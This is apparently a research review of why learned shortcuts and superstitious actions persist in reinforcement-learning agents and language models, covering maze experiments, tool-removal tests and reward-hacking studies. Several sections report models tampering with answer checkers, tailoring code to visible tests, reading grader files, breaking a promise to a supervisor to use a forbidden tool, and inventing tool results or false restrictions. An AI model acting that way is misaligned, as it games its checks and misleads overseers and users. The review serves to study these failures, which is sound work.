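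A tester could also restore one of the other ignored values, such as the value for challenges. If that reduced the win rate just as much, the loss would have little to do with lying specifically. A tester could also train an agent with shuffled rewards for lying, to see how much of the change depends on the link between the lie and its reward.

A tester could adapt the method to superstition by giving free rewards a separate value and delivering them at fixed times, whatever the agent did. If the agent's stored value for free rewards were higher for a useless tap than for idling in the same situation, the difference would be misplaced credit. The tester could measure this difference even if the value had a weight of 0 and so did not affect behaviour.

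### Agents pushed off their usual path

The agents in Invest waited at a particular place, but nobody moved them to see what they would do elsewhere. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) ran this kind of test in *Bad Habits*. In their main task, an agent at the start of a maze sees a green or purple signal and has to walk to the goal of the same colour. It gains a point for the right goal and loses one for the wrong one. The signal appears only at the start, but the agent can remember what it has seen.

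A trained agent takes the upper path after one signal and the lower path after the other, so its position alone indicates the correct goal. It can then ignore the signal after its first move without losing reward. To test whether agents do this, the researchers added a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. The signal and the goals stayed the same, but agents trained with PPO could no longer reliably choose the correct goal.

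Suau and colleagues call the problem policy confounding. They define it by comparing what an agent experiences with what would happen if someone intervened:

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

Here Φ(s) is the part of the situation that the agent uses, such as its position, and R^π is the reward it gets for action a under its policy π. "Do" means that a tester sets that part directly and considers every situation compatible with it. An agent that reaches the green goal on its usual path always gains a point, because it went there after a green signal. If a tester put it there regardless of the signal, it might gain or lose a point. (The definition also covers differences in the next situation.) The coin-toss test for the useless panel relies on the same distinction.

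To check that the agents ignored the signal, the researchers changed its colour in an agent's memory and measured how much this altered the agent's choices. After 10,000 training steps, the change had a strong effect near the goals. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, but the effect at the start of the maze had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped using it there.

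Performance on the altered mazes followed the same course, rising and then falling as the agents settled on one route. Two other mazes gave similar results. In one, the agent normally collects a key on its way to a door, and the test starts it near the door without the key. In the other, a barrier forces it into a row it normally avoids. The results are averages over ten seeds.

Agents trained with DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, did well in both the original and the altered mazes. DQN learns from a store of past experience, which includes routes the agent no longer takes. When the researchers cut this store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, the agents did worse on the ice. This is better evidence that stored experience helps than the comparison between PPO and DQN, which differ in many other ways. Replacing 20 percent of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the problem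 in the signal maze, but not in the maze with the key.

The ice removed a route rather than an action, and moving towards a goal really had caused the rewards in training. The agents mistakenly treated their position as a reliable sign of which goal was right. This isn't a superstition about an action in the sense used here, though a superstition could develop in a similar way if an agent relied on a coincidence produced by its own behaviour. Nor was this obsolete learning, because the rule for earning the reward hadn't changed.

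The agents' poor performance is best described as a lack of recent training on the test situations. They could reach these situations in the original maze, and their early success on the altered versions suggests that they once handled them better. The researchers didn't let the agents continue training on the ice, so we don't know how many wrong goals they would have reached before using the signal again.

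### The follow-up on the advantage function

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) used the same mazes and found that a small change to the learning rule could make PPO agents much more reliable. The change is to the number that multiplies each update. This number can be either the action value Q or the advantage, which is Q minus the average value of situations that look the same to the agent.

In the maze with the key, the last decision shows the difference. An agent that moves right gets a reward of 1 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose its network uses only its position and ignores the key:

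| Chance of choosing the best action | Arrives without the key | Right with key: Q | Right with key: advantage | Right without key: Q | Right without key: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 1.8% | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 90% | Less than 0.1% | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

With Q, a familiar success still produces a full-sized update after the agent has learned the route, while moving right without the key produces none. With the advantage, the familiar success soon produces almost no update, and the rare failure produces a large one.

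Suau proves that this is a general property:

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̄]

P is how often this combination of situation and action occurs among all those that look the same to the agent, and Q̄ is the average value of the others. If the values stay the same, a higher P brings the advantage closer to zero. In the first row of the table, moving right with the key makes up 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of the cases and the rest have an average value of 0.477, so the advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305.

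Both methods would change the policy in the same way if averaged over unlimited experience, but in practice the agent learns from small batches. When it chooses the best action 80 percent of the time, it arrives without the key on 0.3 percent of its visits, so about three in four batches of 100 visits include no such case. Updates based on Q then keep strengthening the move to the right, with nothing in the batch to show that the key matters.

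The experiments used PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, with ten seeds each. Agents that learned from advantages did well in both the original and altered mazes, while those that learned from Q did badly in the altered ones. Larger batches helped the Q agents in two of the three mazes but made little difference in the one with the signal.

This seems to conflict with the earlier failures of PPO, which normally uses advantages. Suau attributes those failures to normalisation, because most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. If a batch contains mostly tiny advantages from familiar successes, rescaling makes them large again. In the maze with the key, agents with normalised advantages did fail the altered version, which supports this explanation.

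The choice of learning rule would also affect a removal test. If an agent learns from Q and an unrewarded tap has a value of 0, the tap produces no update, and the agent becomes less likely to tap only when some other action earns a reward. If the agent learns from the advantage instead, an unrewarded tap makes tapping less likely as long as the agent's average reward is above zero. Two agents with the same superstition could therefore seem to differ in persistence because of their learning rules, so a tester should report which rule the agent uses and whether it normalises.

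Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks, since the three mazes were designed to expose this problem. In the signal maze, the agents that learned from advantages continued to take a variety of routes, while the others settled on one route for each signal. This variety alone could also explain the result, by keeping the signal useful. Training both kinds of agent on the same recorded routes would show how much of the benefit comes from the size of the updates.

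## What removal tests found in language models

A language model uses a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator, by writing a request that another program carries out. A tester can therefore withdraw the tool, or change the wording that accompanied it in training, without altering the model. Finding out why the model makes a particular request is harder, because the companies that train large models rarely publish what they rewarded. The researchers in one experiment avoided this problem by doing the training themselves, but they removed a cue and left the tool in place.

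### A tag that triggers web searches

The "[REFERENCE]" tag described earlier was one of three cues that Yang and colleagues added to factual questions, each in a separate training run. Another looked like a label from a web index, and the third was an instruction to put the final answer between tags. The models were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, and could use web search for the factual questions and Python, a programming language, for the maths problems. The table shows how often each model searched the web on maths problems, where searching doesn't help:

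| Cue | Harder maths, with cue | Harder maths, without | School maths, with cue | School maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "[REFERENCE]" tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

Models trained without a cue searched on less than 4 percent of these problems even when the cue was present, and the untrained model almost never searched. So the meaning of the cues alone can't explain the searches.

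The extra searches would be easy to miss in the scores. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40 percent of the school maths problems. It solved 83.0 percent of the problems with the label and 84.4 percent without it. Yang and colleagues found the shortcut because they counted every search, whether or not it affected the answer.

Most of this is a useful action applied in the wrong place because of a coincidence in the wording, which isn't superstition in the sense used here. Searching did help with factual questions. In these runs, the cue never appeared on a maths problem during training, so no model had been rewarded for searching on a maths problem that contained it.

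Accidental rewards became possible when Yang and colleagues weakened the coincidence by putting the answer-tag instruction on some maths problems too. A model that searched on one of these problems and still solved it received the full reward. The shortcut survived some of this dilution:

| Share of cued training examples that were factual | Extra searches with cue, harder maths | Extra searches with cue, school maths |
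|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

Each row comes from a single training run, so the true decline could be more gradual than the sudden, threshold-like drop between 80 and 70 percent suggests. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the drop would occur at the same point with other cues or longer training. The experiment also can't separate the effect of accidental rewards on the cued maths problems from the effect of the habit that the factual questions taught.

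The shortcut formed only for search, the tool that the model learned to use well. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45 and 50 percent. When the researchers put programming-related cues on the maths problems instead, the trained models made no more unnecessary Python calls on factual questions than models trained without cues. Putting the programming cues on the factual questions raised searches on maths by 3.5 points at most, so a cue apparently also has to suggest the tool. This is limited evidence that skill makes shortcuts more likely, because the comparison involves only two tools and two kinds of question.

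Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the shortcut. The trained model lost 0.5 points for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. Searches on maths problems fell to 0.3 percent or less, with no loss of accuracy. But the penalty applied from the start of training, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an established habit would fade.

### Tests with missing tools

Other researchers take tools away, though usually from models whose training they didn't control. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) describes 575 cases in which a model gets every tool on a list except the one it needs. A person could easily do the missing tool's job in 261 of them, such as adding 1 and 1, but nobody could do it without much effort in the other 314. The distinction matters because a model without a calculator can still add small numbers, while a model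 without a weather service should report that it can't answer.

The benchmark also includes a condition that gives the model only the question, with no tools. This helps show which tools the model already knows from its private training data. Without this condition, a call to a missing tool might look like a guess based on the tools still listed.

The prompt's wording also affects how to interpret a tool call. In the no-tool test of *The Reasoning Trap*, the prompt contains only a statement that the model is a helpful assistant. The prompt for the irrelevant-tool test includes instructions for writing a function call and an invitation to make several rounds of calls. If a model made more calls in that test, it might just be following the instructions. Comparing different models on the same prompt avoids this problem. *The Reasoning Trap* concludes that enhancing a model's reasoning increases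 its tool hallucinations.

A model may invent a tool that resembles a real one. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that has seen a file-deletion tool a thousand times and then calls a disk-wiping tool that doesn't exist. The paper's definition of tool hallucination also includes calls to real tools with made-up settings. A removal test should record those calls separately from calls to nonexistent tools, and log the exact name in each call. A call to the removed tool, or to an invented tool with a similar name, is better evidence of a leftover preference than a call to an unrelated tool.

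Models can learn to call nonexistent tools less often. In *ToolRLA* (2026), a model's calls to invented tools fell from about 8 percent before reinforcement learning to less than 1 percent afterwards. The system listed the valid tools at every step and returned an error when the model used an unknown name. About 5 percent of the model's earlier training examples also showed how to recover from this error. It isn't clear which of these measures reduced the calls. The invented tools also weren't ones that had once worked and then been removed.

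*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) withdraws tools after training models with them. Two models then scored almost the same on school maths as before the training, with one going from 91.6 to 91.4 percent and the other from 85.3 to 85.6. The paper concludes that its training method doesn't make models dependent on tools. The scores are good evidence that the models kept their maths skills, but they don't show whether the models tried to call the missing tools. The problems also didn't require a tool.

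A model may stop calling a tool and still act as if it had a result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) covers a related case, in which the model correctly calls an available tool but gets nothing usable back. Some models then make up a value or treat missing data as zero. Others give no value but blame a policy or restriction that doesn't exist. A removal test should therefore count claims about a tool's results as well as calls to the tool.

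None of these tests compares a model rewarded during training for using the tool with a copy that never had the tool. Without that comparison, a call to a missing tool could come from the reward, from earlier training on text, or from the prompt.

### Closing a rewarded shortcut

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by tampering with the program that checks its answer. The shortcut caused the reward, so a model that keeps trying it after someone blocks it shows obsolete learning, not superstition.

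Three studies changed the situation in different ways. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) deleted a sentence from the prompt. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made the shortcuts harder to reach. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained the models further on something else.

| Study | Could the models still take the shortcut? | What the researchers counted | Result |
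|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Yes | Only successful shortcuts | Fell from nearly 100% to almost none |
| Thaman | Mostly not | Logged shortcuts, including some failed attempts | Fell from 6.5% to 0.8% |
| Højmark and colleagues | Yes | A check on whether the tendency remained | Survived |

In Khalifa and colleagues' task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and its reward depends on whether a checking program accepts the result. The model can also edit the files that define and check the puzzle. The researchers count a run as a shortcut when the program accepts a wrong answer. If a model tampered in 30 of 100 runs, but the tampering failed in 10 of those and the answer was right anyway in another 5, the reported shortcut rate would be 15 percent.

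In one experiment, every training prompt included a sentence describing the loophole. Two models came to exploit it almost every time, and almost stopped when the researchers deleted the sentence. Khalifa and colleagues call the behaviour "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". But the loophole was still open, so this experiment only removed a cue, like the one with search tags. The models may have kept a strong preference for exploiting the loophole that appeared only when the sentence was present. Putting the sentence back would have tested this.

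Shortcuts that models learned without such a sentence spread further. Khalifa and colleagues first trained several models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, about 190 of which happened to contain a shortcut. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B took the shortcut in 96 percent of puzzles. (One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, hardly ever took it.)

The researchers then gave three of the models ordinary programming exercises with only some of the tests visible. They measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests were merely tailored to those tests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3 percent before any of this training to 38 percent after it, and for a version of the model specialised in coding, it rose from 4 to 41 percent. On a harder set of exercises, the rates after training were 14 and 10 percent.

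Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding a preference that moved to an analogue, since Qwen2.5-7B had tampered with the checker in the puzzles but wrote code to suit the visible tests in the exercises. Rewards for the original shortcut probably contributed. When the researchers penalised it more heavily in the puzzles, the rate in the exercises fell from 38 to 15 percent. However, the new shortcut also satisfied the visible tests, so the models weren't choosing a useless action because it resembled a useful one. Another language model did the classifying, and its agreement with human raters was moderate to substantial.

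Thaman's benchmark covers multi-step tasks such as cleaning data and tracing faults in computer logs. He tested thirteen models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In the ordinary version, models could skip required steps or read information meant for the grader. In the hardened version, the environment verified each step and gave models access to fewer files. Their success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

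The models had the same weights in both versions, so they took fewer shortcuts without unlearning anything, much as a rat stops pressing a lever that an experimenter has taken away. Thaman's rules do count some shortcuts that earn nothing, such as attempts to disrupt the grading. But a model can't break the rule against reading a file once the file is gone, even if it would have read it. So although 0.8 percent is a good estimate of how often the hardened environment failed, it is a poor estimate of how strongly the models still favoured shortcuts.

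The benchmark provides some evidence against frequent substitution. If models had often replaced a blocked shortcut with another that the rules recognised, the total would have stayed higher. But the hardening blocked several kinds of shortcut at once, so models had few alternatives left.

Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. The researchers trained copies of both on about 9,200 invented documents each, then confirmed that the copies "retain their reward-hacking tendencies". The documents described which coding styles various authorities preferred and didn't mention tampering. This training neither blocked nor punished tampering, so the models never experienced it failing, and their habit doesn't meet this report's standard for persistence.

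One copy of a model read documents saying that the automated grader preferred a compact way of building lists and that users preferred a longer one, while another copy read the reverse. The difference between the copies' coding styles measures how much the model follows what it believes the grader rewards. Averaged over comparisons with three other authorities, this difference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that had learned to tamper with tests. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The training therefore seems to have affected more than the particular shortcut, though much less in Kimi K2.5 than in gpt-oss-120b.

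Højmark and colleagues ran an experiment resembling the latent-extinction test, in which a rat finds its food cup empty. They used versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training. Each model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed that tool to finish its task. When a late version read that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87 percent of the time. When it read that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted tasks finished, the rate was 9 percent. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent.

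The late version could change its behaviour this much without trying the action and failing to get a reward, which a table of stored action values couldn't do. Both copies read a lot about honesty, so the mention of honesty alone doesn't explain the gap between them. However, the result comes from one family of models.

### Reasoning that outlives its use

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the answer, but it also makes the reasoning that came before a rewarded answer more likely. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that models can therefore keep writing text that accompanied reward in training, even though it doesn't help them reach the answer. If each word counts as an action, this closely resembles Skinner's explanation of his pigeons' behavior.

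The post's main example is a model that approves or rejects loan applications. It is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. Early in training, the model might write a paragraph about a Canadian applicant's steady job and then approve the loan. The reward strengthens both the approval and the paragraph. The model may eventually learn to use nationality without mentioning it, but nothing in particular would make it stop writing about jobs.

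Andy Arditi, one of the researchers behind the loan experiment, tested this by making the trained model answer immediately:

| Condition | Decisions that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its reasoning first | 99.5% |
| No reasoning, original prompt | 73.6% |
| No reasoning, prompt changed to ask only for a decision | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the model can do without its reasoning most of the time. If guessing would be right half the time, the model kept between 48 and 63 percent of its advantage over guessing without it. The post attributes the loss to the unfamiliar situation, which is plausible, since changing the prompt recovered almost eight points. But the reasoning may also have helped the model answer correctly.

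Deleting a model's reasoning removes both the words and the extra computation that comes with writing them, so it can't separate their effects. Replacing the text could help. A tester could insert reasoning of the same length written for another applicant. If the decision followed the inserted text, the reasoning would matter. If the model still followed the hidden rule for the current applicant, the original words probably weren't needed, though the extra computation might be.

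Some useless reasoning passages may have helped the model early in training, before it could reach the answer without them, which makes them closer to obsolete learning than to superstition. To tell these apart from passages that may never have helped, a tester would need to repeat the deletion test on copies of the model saved throughout training.

The loan experiments provide some evidence that correlation with reward affects what a model writes in its reasoning. After training, the model tended to mention the relevant detail more often if mentioning it had gone with correct decisions before training, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. For example, under a rule that approved only applicants with a negative net income, an untrained model that discussed income would usually decide wrongly. Training could therefore favour reasoning that ignored income, even though income determined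 the reward.

In the comments on the post, one reader doubted that useless text would survive a length penalty, at least on familiar problems where only answers are rewarded. The author agreed that a penalty would probably remove it, but warned that the model might learn to hide reasoning in fewer words. The objection is reasonable because a model has no reason to drop text that isn't penalized. The yoked model copies described earlier also mostly abandoned an answer that carried a penalty.

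Strange-looking reasoning can also be useful. QwQ, an open reasoning model, sometimes drifts into garbled language before giving a clear answer. Making it answer from only the reasoning before the garbled text increases its wrong answers by 36 percent. The cut also removes all later reasoning, so some of the added errors may come from having less reasoning of any kind. Across repeated answers to the same questions, the readability of the reasoning has almost no correlation with whether the answer is right. The garbled passages therefore seem to help somewhat, but no more than ordinary language would.

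### Stated judgements about causes

Some studies of language models test judgement instead of learned behaviour. In a contingency-judgement task, the model reads a set of cases and rates how well one thing causes another. For example, 60 of 100 patients might recover after taking a pill, and 60 of another 100 without it. ΔP is zero, so a model that rates the pill as fairly effective is wrong.

This mistake resembles superstition, but it doesn't show that rewards have strengthened any action. The model's weights don't change as it reads the cases, and it never chooses whether anyone takes the pill. The task also doesn't remove an action and check whether a preference for it persists. A high rating might come from a general assumption that pills work, or from the wording of the scale.

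A model's actions can also differ from what it says. In their early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that trained models reliably repeated a new belief when asked about it directly but often didn't use it in later tasks. A model might correctly rate a tool as useless and still call it, or overrate the tool and never call it. Testers can also ask the model to rate the tool, but they should record the rating separately from the model's calls.

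### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what triggers the behaviour. When every rewarded shortcut follows the same sentence, training can make the shortcut more likely after that sentence without changing much else, so deleting the sentence has a large effect. If no particular sentence accompanies the shortcut, training may link it to something more common, such as the presence of tests. This would explain why one shortcut in Khalifa and colleagues' study almost vanished while another spread to new tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because they don't report how the models trained with the sentence performed on the programming exercises.

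Yang and colleagues' models also had less training, making about 15,000 attempts in each run, while Khalifa and colleagues' models made up to about 160,000. This may partly explain why the search habit reached only 40 percent while the puzzle shortcut reached 96 percent, although the models were also learning very different things. Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of their 2,000 worked examples that contained shortcuts. Models began taking shortcuts sooner when the share was 10 or 20 percent than when it was 5 percent.

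The kind of training may also matter. Thaman compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, took shortcuts in 13.9 percent of cases, while DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples, did so in 0.6 percent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

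More training doesn't necessarily give a model more experience of a shortcut failing. None of these studies stopped rewarding a learned shortcut, left it available, and counted how often the model tried it during further training. Their results can't show how many failures a model needs before it stops using the shortcut. Failures alone might not make a model stop. They didn't for the small puzzle-playing models that never succeeded with the alternative tool.

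The choice of measure can even reverse the conclusion. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a small model trained on maths problems with the answer leaked as a hint. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the researchers removed the hint or replaced it with a wrong one. A model that copies a wrong hint is still taking the shortcut. A tester would see this only by counting copied hints, because a count of correct answers would suggest that the shortcut had ended in both cases.

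Sampling settings can also affect the measured rate. Khalifa and colleagues' most persistent model took the shortcut in 96 percent of puzzles when it always chose its most likely next word and in 85 percent at a temperature of 1. For another model, which had learned a different shortcut, the rate was about 60 percent at both settings. Two testers who used different temperatures could therefore get different results for the same model.

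Models use shortcuts more often when the honest solution takes more work. Thaman made harder versions of his tasks without changing the available shortcuts, and the rate of shortcut use rose in all thirteen models, for example from 11.8 to 19.6 percent in o3. If a tester closed a shortcut and also made the task easier, the model might try the shortcut less often because the task was easier, not because it had unlearned the shortcut.
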